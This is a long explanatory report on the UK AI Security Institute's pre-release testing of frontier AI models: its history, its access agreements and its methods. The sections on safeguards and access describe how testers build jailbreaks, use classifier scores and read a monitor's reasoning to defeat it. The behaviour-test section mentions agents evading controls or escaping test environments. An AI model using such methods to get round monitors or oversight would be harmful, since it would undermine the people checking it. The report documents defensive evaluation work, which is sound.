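# The UK AI Security Institute's testing of frontier AI models before release, 2023–2026

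## What is the AI Security Institute, and what is a pre-deployment test?

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government that tests the most capable artificial intelligence models for risks to national security and public safety. It runs some of these tests, called pre-deployment tests, before a model's developer, usually an American company, releases the model to the public. The institute needs the developer's agreement to do this, because no British law gives it a right to see an unreleased model. The main developers that have given it access are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

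### Origins and change of name

The institute began as a smaller team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 and soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair was the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The government wanted its own staff to be able to examine the newest models, so that it would not have to rely on developers' claims about them. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the government early or priority access to their models. In November, at the first international AI Safety Summit, ministers turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

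A year later, *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, divided the work into assessing models, encouraging safety research elsewhere, and agreeing standards with companies and other governments. By then, about ten governments had founded similar bodies. The institute had signed an agreement in April 2024 with its US counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and the two had run several joint testing exercises.

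On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. An early grant programme fits that focus. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund offering up to £200,000 per project for research on topics such as protecting critical systems from failure and preventing the misuse of AI.

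The change is harder to see in the testing itself. Ilott and Leung listed five subjects in 2024: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards, and effects on society. Ten months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) had almost the same list, with "human influence" in place of effects on society. The new name probably mattered more to the institute's standing with ministers and foreign governments than to its testers' daily work.

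### Place in government, money and staff

Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector moves to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. At the end of November the footer of the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

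Hogarth, still the chair, was unhappy about the upheaval and warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Such departures would hurt a testing body more than most, since it depends on a fairly small number of specialists whom AI companies would also like to hire. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are now the institute's directors, and in late November 2026 they briefed the prime minister on growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

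The institute's known budget consists of two sums. In the 2025 Spending Review, the government set aside £240 million for the institute out of £2 billion for its AI action plan (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30; if the institute's share covers the same years, it averages £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government added £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that this money was in the Budget. The Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, so the institute's combined annual budget can't yet be calculated.

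The AI Security Institute claimed "over 100 technical staff" on its home page in October 2026, including former senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The page gives no total that includes policy and administrative staff.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and draft a letter. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee contrasted this with conventional tools, which perform a specific task, and observed that AI's full potential is still unclear. This range of uses also makes testing difficult, because a developer cannot list everything users will ask of a frontier model in the way that a brake manufacturer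 can list the conditions in which its brakes have to work.

The frontier also moves, and the institute's comparison of public models gives some idea of how quickly. The institute compared the hacking ability of two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with that of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

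### Testing what a model can do

The institute's tests fall into three kinds, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A capability test measures how much a model can do in a dangerous field when nothing restricts it. Ilott and Leung described several methods. Testers use automated benchmarks to ask a model hundreds of questions for a quick measure. In red teaming, experts on a particular threat work with the model by hand through detailed scenarios. In a human uplift study, which resembles a medical trial, the institute recruits people, perhaps novices or computer science undergraduates, and measures whether those with AI help get further in a potentially harmful task than those without it.

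Hacking tests can be scored more automatically. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text, so scoring only requires checking whether it found the string. A cyber range is a larger test environment, a simulated computer network where testers can safely let a full attack of many steps run. For both, testers turn the model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a command line, and a scaffold, which is software that runs in a loop, returning the result of each action to the model so that it can choose the next.

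Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, better tools or extra training. Poor elicitation can make a strong model look weak. The institute runs its tests on Inspect, a software platform that it wrote and then released for anyone to use. According to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some of the leading developers have adopted it.

Testers may want a version of a model with its safeguards off, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Suppose a developer lends the institute a new model, and the testers set it fifty exercises in breaking into a hospital's computer network. The version intended for the public refuses forty-eight and solves two. The model could be bad at hacking, or it could be good at hacking but trained to refuse. So the testers ask for a helpful-only version, which the developer has not trained to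 refuse harmful requests, and it solves forty. The testers now know that only the refusals stop ordinary users from getting competent help with hacking. If the helpful-only version had also solved only two, a way around the refusals would have mattered much less.

The institute does this with real models too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* describes results that the institute published on 1 December 2026 from testing two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop such systems from assisting in attacks, and no human team defended the network. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models could do. But a real company might have people watching its network, so these results don't predict how often a real attack would succeed.

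### Testing whether the safeguards hold

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harm. In a safeguard test, these stay on and the testers act as attackers. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model give help the safeguards should block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, because whoever discovers it can share it with people who need no skill to use it. The time and expertise the testers needed matter as well as whether they succeeded, since no one expects a safeguard to stop every attacker forever.

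Capability and safeguard results need to be read together. A jailbreak that would only embarrass the developer of a model with little dangerous knowledge would endanger the public in a model that could help someone build a weapon. The institute says in its factsheet that it works with companies to strengthen their safeguards based on what its testers find.

### Testing how a model behaves when left to act

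The tests described so far are designed around a person who wants to do harm. In a behaviour test, the testers instead give an agent an ordinary job and watch whether it stays within its instructions, accesses systems unrelated to the job, or gets round the controls people have put on it.

Tests of behaviour look at what a model does unasked. They are easily confused with tests of autonomy, which measure whether the model is capable of carrying out a long task without help. A model able to break out of a closed test environment might never try, and a weaker one might try often and fail.

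Governments had put this worry in writing by May 2024, when 28 international partners at a summit in Seoul agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without mitigations, including the potential ability to evade human oversight. By late 2026 there were actual cases, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* refers to a series in which frontier models hacked organisations, including governments, during testing.

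### Before release and after it

Any of these tests can take place before or after a model's release. Before release, the developer can still act on a finding by repairing a filter, holding back a feature or delaying the launch. But the institute has only the testing window, the time between getting access and the release, to do its work. It may also have to test a checkpoint, a version saved during the model's development, which may differ from the version that goes on sale. The public often learns about a pre-deployment test from the system card, the developer's own report on a model's abilities, risks and tests.

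After release, testers can take their time and examine the product that people use, but by then anyone who wants to misuse the model has access to it too. Timing matters even more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot reliably recall a model once people have copied it. Some releases fall in between, with the developer first giving the model only to selected customers.

The institute tests models "before and after deployment", according to its factsheet, so whether a model was public when the institute tested it has to be checked case by case. Ilott and Leung reported evaluations of 16 models in the first year, but they had just mentioned both their work with developers and their regular tests of publicly available models, so 16 should not be taken as a count of pre-release tests. The Straits Times article about the two OpenAI models said, as background, that the institute gains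 access "prior to launch". A reader could conclude that both models were unreleased, but OpenAI had begun to release one of them, GPT-6 Astra, about three months before the institute published its results.

### Legal status

The institute is not a regulator and cannot block a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that, while cooperation is voluntary, nobody can be sure that companies will share unreleased models or report incidents, or that anything will happen when public and company judgements about safety conflict. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides what to do. Companies assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*,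 they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

The institute also does not approve models. Ilott and Leung insisted that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. They added that it cannot publish all its results, which often contain sensitive material. A developer's report that the institute tested a model therefore does not mean that the model passed anything, and the testers may have findings about a model even if the institute has published none.

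The institute can also lose access to models for reasons outside its control. The Trump administration blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

In 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence. Two years later the committee found that there was still no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training and delay or prohibit deployment, with the institute supplying technical evidence. Separating the two makes some sense because the committee credits the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and the talent it can attract, and a body that can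 punish companies may find both harder to keep. The committee acknowledges that even a regulator would face difficulty because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

In the meantime, on 19 October 2026, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment should help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent a repeat. Commentators disagree about its scope. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the government could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, reads the clause as a power to gather information after an incident in which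 someone has lost control of an AI agent, and complains that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Miller's reading is closer to the government's description, but both are opinion pieces, and the government has left the detail to later regulations. Both writers describe powers for the government as a whole, and neither claims that the institute itself would gain a right to see models before release.

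MPs were still debating the bill in late November. A few days later, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help in independently evaluating their models.

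## What early access was promised in 2023, and what was delivered by the end of 2024?

In 2023, AI companies gave the British government two sets of assurances about access. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the first in the spring, to the taskforce that preceded the institute. A larger group gave the second in November, at the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. When critics in 2024 accused companies of breaking their word, they usually meant the Bletchley assurances, although the spring pledge came closer to a promise of access.

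### The pledge to the taskforce

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the three companies' chief executives in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release. He announced the deal in June at a technology conference in London, saying that the companies had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

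The companies had promised early or priority access. Early access would let officials see a model before the public did, while priority access might only put them at the front of the queue for a model already on sale. TIME reported that officials and companies had negotiated this wording without settling the technical details, so a small team in Downing Street had to work out afterwards what the companies had promised. TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what type of data the companies would share. The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request once it became clear that a chat interface would be enough for their planned tests. According to TIME, officials learned that keeping the companies cooperative mattered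 more than pressing demands that might lose them their access.

### The wording at Bletchley Park

On the first day of the summit, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration about the risks of AI. On the second day, 2 November, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and several companies met to discuss testing. China was not part of this group.

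The official record of that session is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of a meeting's conclusions and is not signed by participants. It lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the summary, everyone present "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing the next generation of models, and acknowledged that tests should take place both before and after deployment. But the summary contains no commitment by any company to give the institute a model, and it does not specify when a test would start, how long it would last or what would follow from a bad result.

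In a clause of the summary that received little attention at the time, governments recognised a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models developed "within their countries", under their own laws and in cooperation with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies on the list are American, so this wording would give the US government the main responsibility for their models. The summary preserves governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, but it does not give them a right to test those models before release.

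Sunak (2023) went further when he closed the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, he announced a "landmark agreement" to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before their release. He then welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", but did not explain what this would involve. This was his only mention of access in connection with the companies.

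A promise to work together on testing commits a company to much less than a promise of access to unreleased models. A company can work with a government on testing by helping to write benchmarks, by running the tests itself and sharing the scores, or by letting officials examine a model that is already on sale. Pre-release access means that officials can use a new model before the public can, and early enough to learn something from it. A company that launches a model officials have not seen breaks a promise of access, but it can still keep a promise to work together through almost any contact with the institute.

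The companies' statements that day were mostly about working together. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes senior figures at seven of the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to working with the institute and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "partnering closely", while Brad Smith of Microsoft committed his company to supporting it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was the most specific, offering help with "effective and workable benchmarks to evaluate models". None of the seven mentioned letting the institute test a model before release.

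The government was also inconsistent about what it had secured. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper for Parliament, ministers wrote that companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access and that they "will seek" access for the institute too. They would not have needed to seek access that companies had already promised at the summit, yet the sentence was still there after an update in January 2024. But on 9 November, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the science department told MPs that companies at the summit had made "commitments" that would let the institute test their frontier models before deployment. This is the strongest official wording from the period, but it is a minister's description, and the department included neither the text of the commitments nor a list of the companies that had made them.

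As far as the public record shows, neither the government nor any company has published a signed agreement on testing from the summit. Some press accounts made the outcome sound firmer than it was. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons, called participating countries "signatories". Infosecurity Magazine reported that companies would deepen access to their future models before these went public, which is more than Sunak had said about access. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, reported that eight leading AI labs had agreed to give several governments early access. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) called it unclear whether the agreement was binding. The agreement was voluntary, as Landi (2023) reported the same day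 in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says*, although Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary later.

The number of companies varies between accounts. Infosecurity Magazine listed nine names but counted eight companies, presumably because Google owns Google DeepMind. The chair's statement lists ten names, including xAI, which was not on the magazine's list.

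### Companies ask for clarity

On 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that the institute had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He did not name the models or the companies. He also described the Bletchley agreement more plainly than the chair's statement had, writing that companies "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released".

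That same week the Financial Times reported that the companies were urging the institute to speed up, and wanted to know how long tests would take and what would happen if testers found faults (Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). People close to the companies pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of a test. Hogarth replied on LinkedIn with the same sentence about what companies had agreed. A government spokesperson told the newspaper that testing was already under way, that pre-deployment access was one of the key agreements companies had "signed up to", and that the government would expect companies to deal with any risks before launch.

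These complaints suggest that at least some companies were taking part, since a company that had refused all tests would have little reason to ask how long they took. They also suggest that, three months after the summit, the two sides had not agreed on some of the most basic terms. The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, apparently a copy of another outlet's summary of the same story, adds that the institute had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra.

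In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published on 9 February 2024, the institute wrote that countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing". This is close to the chair's statement and much weaker than Hogarth's version four days earlier. The institute also said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk, using rough indicators such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. Broken promises are therefore hard to count, because a missing test might mean that a company had refused or that the institute had chosen to spend its time on other work.

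In the March Budget the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, said that the institute had tested a model before its deployment. Neither he nor Hogarth, who repeated the statement in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), named the model. It may well have been Gemini Ultra, because three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that the institute had tested it before release, and no one has publicly identified another model that the institute tested so early.

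### Claude 3 and the Politico report

Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 before the UK institute had tested them. The following month Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute pre-release access. Four people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not let the institute test them.

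The Center for AI Safety summarised Politico's reporting as showing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models before deployment, and concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. For OpenAI and Meta, the summary went further than the reporting, because they had not yet released the models and could still have shared them. Anthropic had already launched its model.

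Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He also said that Anthropic was working with the institute on how governments might do such testing. Anthropic seems to have accepted the principle but not yet agreed the procedure, even though ten months had passed since Sunak announced the first pledge.

Clegg objected in principle, saying that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the British and American governments had agreed to cooperate on testing, which weakens his objection because one test could serve both. But Clegg's position was consistent with his November offer to help with benchmarks, and the chair's statement had linked governments' testing role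 to models developed in their own countries. Sources at other companies had more practical worries, including leaks of intellectual property and launch delays.

A participant in an online discussion of Politico's article wrote that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called it very wrong. Those people reportedly said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release, but that they could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. This account is second-hand and anonymous. The secrecy explanation is plausible, because a company that confirmed such a test would also reveal that it had a new model on the way. Even if the account is true, it would not change the position on Claude 3, which was already on sale. Clark's remarks imply that Anthropic had not yet worked out how to let a government test a model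 before release.

Hogarth responded only in general terms, writing in the UK AISI progress report of May 2024 that there had been "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and that the institute would share more in due course. "Engagement" could mean access or meetings. He also described what was agreed at Bletchley more mildly than he had in February, writing that the companies, including Meta, had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". That same month the institute published its first test results, all from models that were already public.

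### Tests with names attached

In June 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that the institute had tested a near-final version before deployment. It was the first pre-release test that a developer had publicly credited to the institute. The institute had shared its results with its US counterpart, partly addressing Clegg's complaint about separate tests in every country.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before deployment. These committed the two companies to the US government, but not to the British one. By October UK AISI claimed to have done "several pre-deployment tests". On 22 October Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the British and American institutes had tested together beforehand. UK AISI (2024) published an overview of the tests on 19 November, four weeks after the release.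 The last pre-release test known by the end of the year was of OpenAI's o1, a model designed to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Status when the institute tested it | How the test, or its absence, became public |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Unreleased | Unnamed sources, in TIME, January 2025 |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | No test before release in March 2024 | Politico, April 2024 |
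| Four language models from major companies | Public, April 2024 | UK AISI, May 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Unreleased, near-final version | Anthropic, at launch in June 2024 |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Unreleased | UK AISI, November 2024 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Unreleased | OpenAI, at launch in late 2024 |

These tests account for at most half of the 16 models in the institute's first-year count, and the institute has not said how many of the others were unreleased. TIME reported "at least three" pre-release tests, apparently counting the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one.

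Officials said that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading", according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). They wanted to work with more companies and thought the promised legislation would make this easier. The three developers they named, a year after the summit, were the same three that had made the pledge to Sunak before it.

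### A broken promise or a vague one?

The claim that companies broke a commitment is based largely on the government's descriptions of what they had agreed, especially the ministerial statement of 9 November and Hogarth's version in February. Others repeated these descriptions as fact. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI policy, says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made a voluntary commitment before the summit to give the AI Safety Institute pre-release access. But the AI Safety Institute did not open until the summit's second day, and the pledge Sunak announced in June was to the taskforce and did not include Microsoft. The Ada Lovelace Institute may have known of a private commitment, or it may have merged the June pledge with later assurances.

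Commenters on the Center for AI Safety newsletter also disagreed about whether the companies had made such a commitment. One suspected that they never had, and that the story had grown in the retelling. Another, defending the newsletter's account, replied that the companies had not denied making an agreement when Politico approached them. The defender thought the most likely explanation was a verbal agreement whose spirit the companies had violated, even if they had broken no specific written promise. A third commenter suspected that the companies had agreed only to the testing session at Bletchley. The defender accepted that in that case they had violated nothing, and revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

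The companies' silence seems to be weak evidence that they made a secret promise. A company still negotiating with the institute would have had good reason not to contradict a prime minister in public, whether or not his account was accurate. The institute also had reason to be discreet. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". But the companies benefited from the impression that they had agreed to government testing, and they could have corrected it at any time.

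The documents on Bletchley suggest that the agreement was vague and that access came late but was real. The only published text records a shared aim, the companies' statements contain no promise of access, and the government was still planning to "seek" it on the day it launched the institute. The government was at least partly at fault, because ministers and then Hogarth described the outcome as firmer than anything they had published.

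The companies' record on the spring pledge is harder to excuse. If TIME's account is right, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei each agreed in May 2023 to give access before release, and the public wording was looser. Google DeepMind seems to have given access first, by early 2024. Anthropic launched Claude 3 without a British test, then provided Claude 3.5 Sonnet for testing about three months later. OpenAI's first publicly named pre-release test, of o1, came more than a year after Sunak's announcement. None of the three had agreed to a deadline, so these look more like delays than refusals, but Claude 3 reached the public without the test Sunak believed he had secured.

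No model from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection, Mistral or xAI appears among the pre-release tests named by the end of 2024, although all six companies are on the Bletchley list. The accusation of a broken promise is weakest against Meta, which had not joined the spring pledge and had offered at Bletchley to help with benchmarks. The missing tests of its models are no less important, because the government had asked the institute to prepare to test open-source models before launch, and Meta was a leading publisher of models that anyone can download.

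## On what terms do companies share unreleased models with the institute?

AI companies share unreleased models with the institute voluntarily, under agreements that, as far as the public record shows, neither side has published. The government has published broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These mix economic ambitions with a few lines on security, and none commits the company to provide a model before release. In practice, the institute has received much more access than the memoranda promise. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described what they had given the institute's testers, including unfinished safeguards, models without refusals and confidential internal documents.

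### What the published texts promise

Anthropic's memorandum came first. Dario Amodei and Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, signed it on 13 February 2025. Most of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns public services, science and start-ups. In the one clause on the institute, the two sides agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to work together to reduce those risks. The clause does not mention testing, unreleased models or deadlines. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026 without first giving it to the institute, which the memorandum did not require it to do.

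OpenAI's memorandum followed on 21 July 2025 and is looser still. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the government will collaborate to understand capabilities and security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. OpenAI called the contents "non-binding commitments to explore". These terms understate the existing collaboration. The institute's testers had been attacking the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 since May, when neither product was public, and the memorandum does not mention this work.

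Of the three memoranda, only Google DeepMind's mentions access to models. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, which the government published on 11 December 2025, the company undertakes to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The arrangement lasts 36 months. The pledge of spring 2023 also used the word "priority", which is just as ambiguous here. "Technical" suggests something better than a customer's account, but the memorandum does not define it. The phrase appears in a sentence about joint research that does not mention tests before release.

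Isaac and Larter (2025) of Google DeepMind wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, and that the new deal broadened the partnership from testing to research. The research topics include monitoring models' reasoning, the emotional effects of AI on users, and simulations of AI's effects on the economy. The memorandum therefore seems to add to an older testing arrangement whose terms are not public. When the AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google had already begun a limited release of the model, so the announcement is evidence of priority access but not necessarily of access before release.

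All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Each also says that it does not affect any binding agreements. This wording allows for a contract on testing but does not prove that one exists, because lawyers routinely add it.

Microsoft made agreements with AISI and its US counterpart, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on the same day in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint research on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, on how well safeguards work, and on how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations, but does not mention unreleased models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* opens by mentioning collaborative work "to test Microsoft's frontier models" under both agreements, but its paragraph on Britain lists only research.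 CAISI expected to evaluate models before deployment, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* fits the American agreement better than the British one.

Insurance Journal's report also covered Google's and xAI's agreements with CAISI, but it mentioned a British equivalent only for Microsoft. By late October 2026 AISI had announced no partnership with xAI or Meta on its blog, though it had announced one with ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, on the security and social effects of synthetic speech. Some press accounts still list Meta as a participant, such as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, which names it among the companies whose models the institute tests "before wider deployment". Meta may have a private arrangement, or the article may have confused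 tests of unreleased models with tests of Meta's public ones. Without a published agreement or a named Meta model, the claim is weak evidence that the institute gets Meta's models before release.

The most important terms are probably in documents that outsiders have not seen. ITPro reported that Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told the chair of the Commons business committee in September 2026 that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". Anthropic has mentioned its "respective agreements" with the British and American bodies, and OpenAI has mentioned its voluntary agreements with both. The Indian Express reported that the institute gets models before deployment under such agreements. But outsiders cannot find out how much notice a company must give, whether it must explain a refusal, who decides what the institute may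 publish, or when the agreement expires.

There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy, since a full agreement might describe security measures or reveal which products a company plans to test. But these reasons do not apply to the basic terms, and keeping those private means that MPs cannot check whether a company has kept to them. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, expressed only qualified confidence after the government restored access that the White House had interrupted the month before. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quoted him as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

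### How deep the access goes

Access to a model can range from a chat window to the ability to retrain it. The most limited form is the ordinary interface, where a tester types requests and reads answers as a customer would. Testers can use it to learn how the product responds under pressure and whether a jailbreak works on it, but they learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done. The institute needs no special agreement for this kind of access once a model is on sale, but before release it needs the company to open the interface early.

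The next level is the model with its filters switched off. Many developers use filters called classifiers, separate programs that block harmful requests and answers. With these off, testers face only the refusals that the developer has trained into the model. If a request for dangerous instructions succeeds only with the filters off, the filters were blocking it. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic provided versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each better-protected version.

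OpenAI worked in a similar way from May 2025. It says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it selectively disabled some protections so that testers could probe single parts of the system. It also turned off the system that bans accounts, which matters because safeguard testers repeatedly do things that would normally get an account banned.

Both companies also supplied helpful-only versions, which give testers deeper access. Anthropic says these versions allow testers to score harmful outputs precisely, as well as measure what a model can do, but it does not explain the scoring method. Presumably testers can compare an answer they got through a jailbreak with the answer the helpful-only version of the same model gives freely. If the jailbroken answer is full of errors that the other lacks, the jailbreak got past the safeguard but made the answer less useful.

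Reports often don't specify which of these versions the institute had. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported only that the safeguards were disabled on the two OpenAI models in the institute's December 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. This could mean that OpenAI removed the filters, supplied helpful-only versions, or did both. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as de Zoete told the committee chair, but the runs in the December results may have come later.

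Testers can learn still more from a model's chain of thought, the text that some models write while working towards an answer. OpenAI let the institute read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which are models that judge whether a conversation breaks OpenAI's rules. A tester could see from this, for example, that a monitor had allowed a request because the user claimed to be a vaccine researcher, and build the next attack on that mistake. The chain of thought of the model under test could show other things, such as whether it had recognised that it was being tested, but OpenAI's post does not mention access to that.

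Anthropic gave the testers direct access to its classifiers' scores. If a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5, a tester who sees only that a request was blocked cannot tell whether it scored 0.51 or 0.99. Access to the scores lets the tester change one phrase at a time and see whether the score falls. Anthropic wrote that this real-time data sped up the discovery of weaknesses.

The deepest access the institute has asked for is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples the testers choose. This would show how much of a model's ability ordinary prompting misses, and whether a small amount of extra training removes its refusals. The institute can fine-tune a model without the company's help if the weights are public. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard,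 but one that might not survive fine-tuning. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned fine-tuning in its account of the access it gave the institute. Either company may have provided it privately, but there is no documented case.

Both companies also shared information beyond the models themselves. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, known vulnerabilities, and detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests. OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse. Both let the institute attack prototype safeguards before they went live. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the access was in-depth and included non-public tools and details of safeguards. By July 2026 the institute was also testing the monitors that AI companies use internally.

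Google DeepMind's terms are much less clear. Isaac and Larter promise access to "our proprietary models, data and ideas", which could include all the levels of access described here or very few of them.

Deep access makes the tests less realistic. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not see its monitors' reasoning or be immune from account bans, and that some of the failures the institute found would be much harder for outsiders to find. A jailbreak from such a test is therefore not by itself evidence that the public product is dangerous. But the extra information partly makes up for the institute's small team having only a limited number of weeks, while the many people who want to break a popular product can take as long as they like. Deep access also suits the purpose of the tests, which is to find weaknesses so that the developer can fix them.

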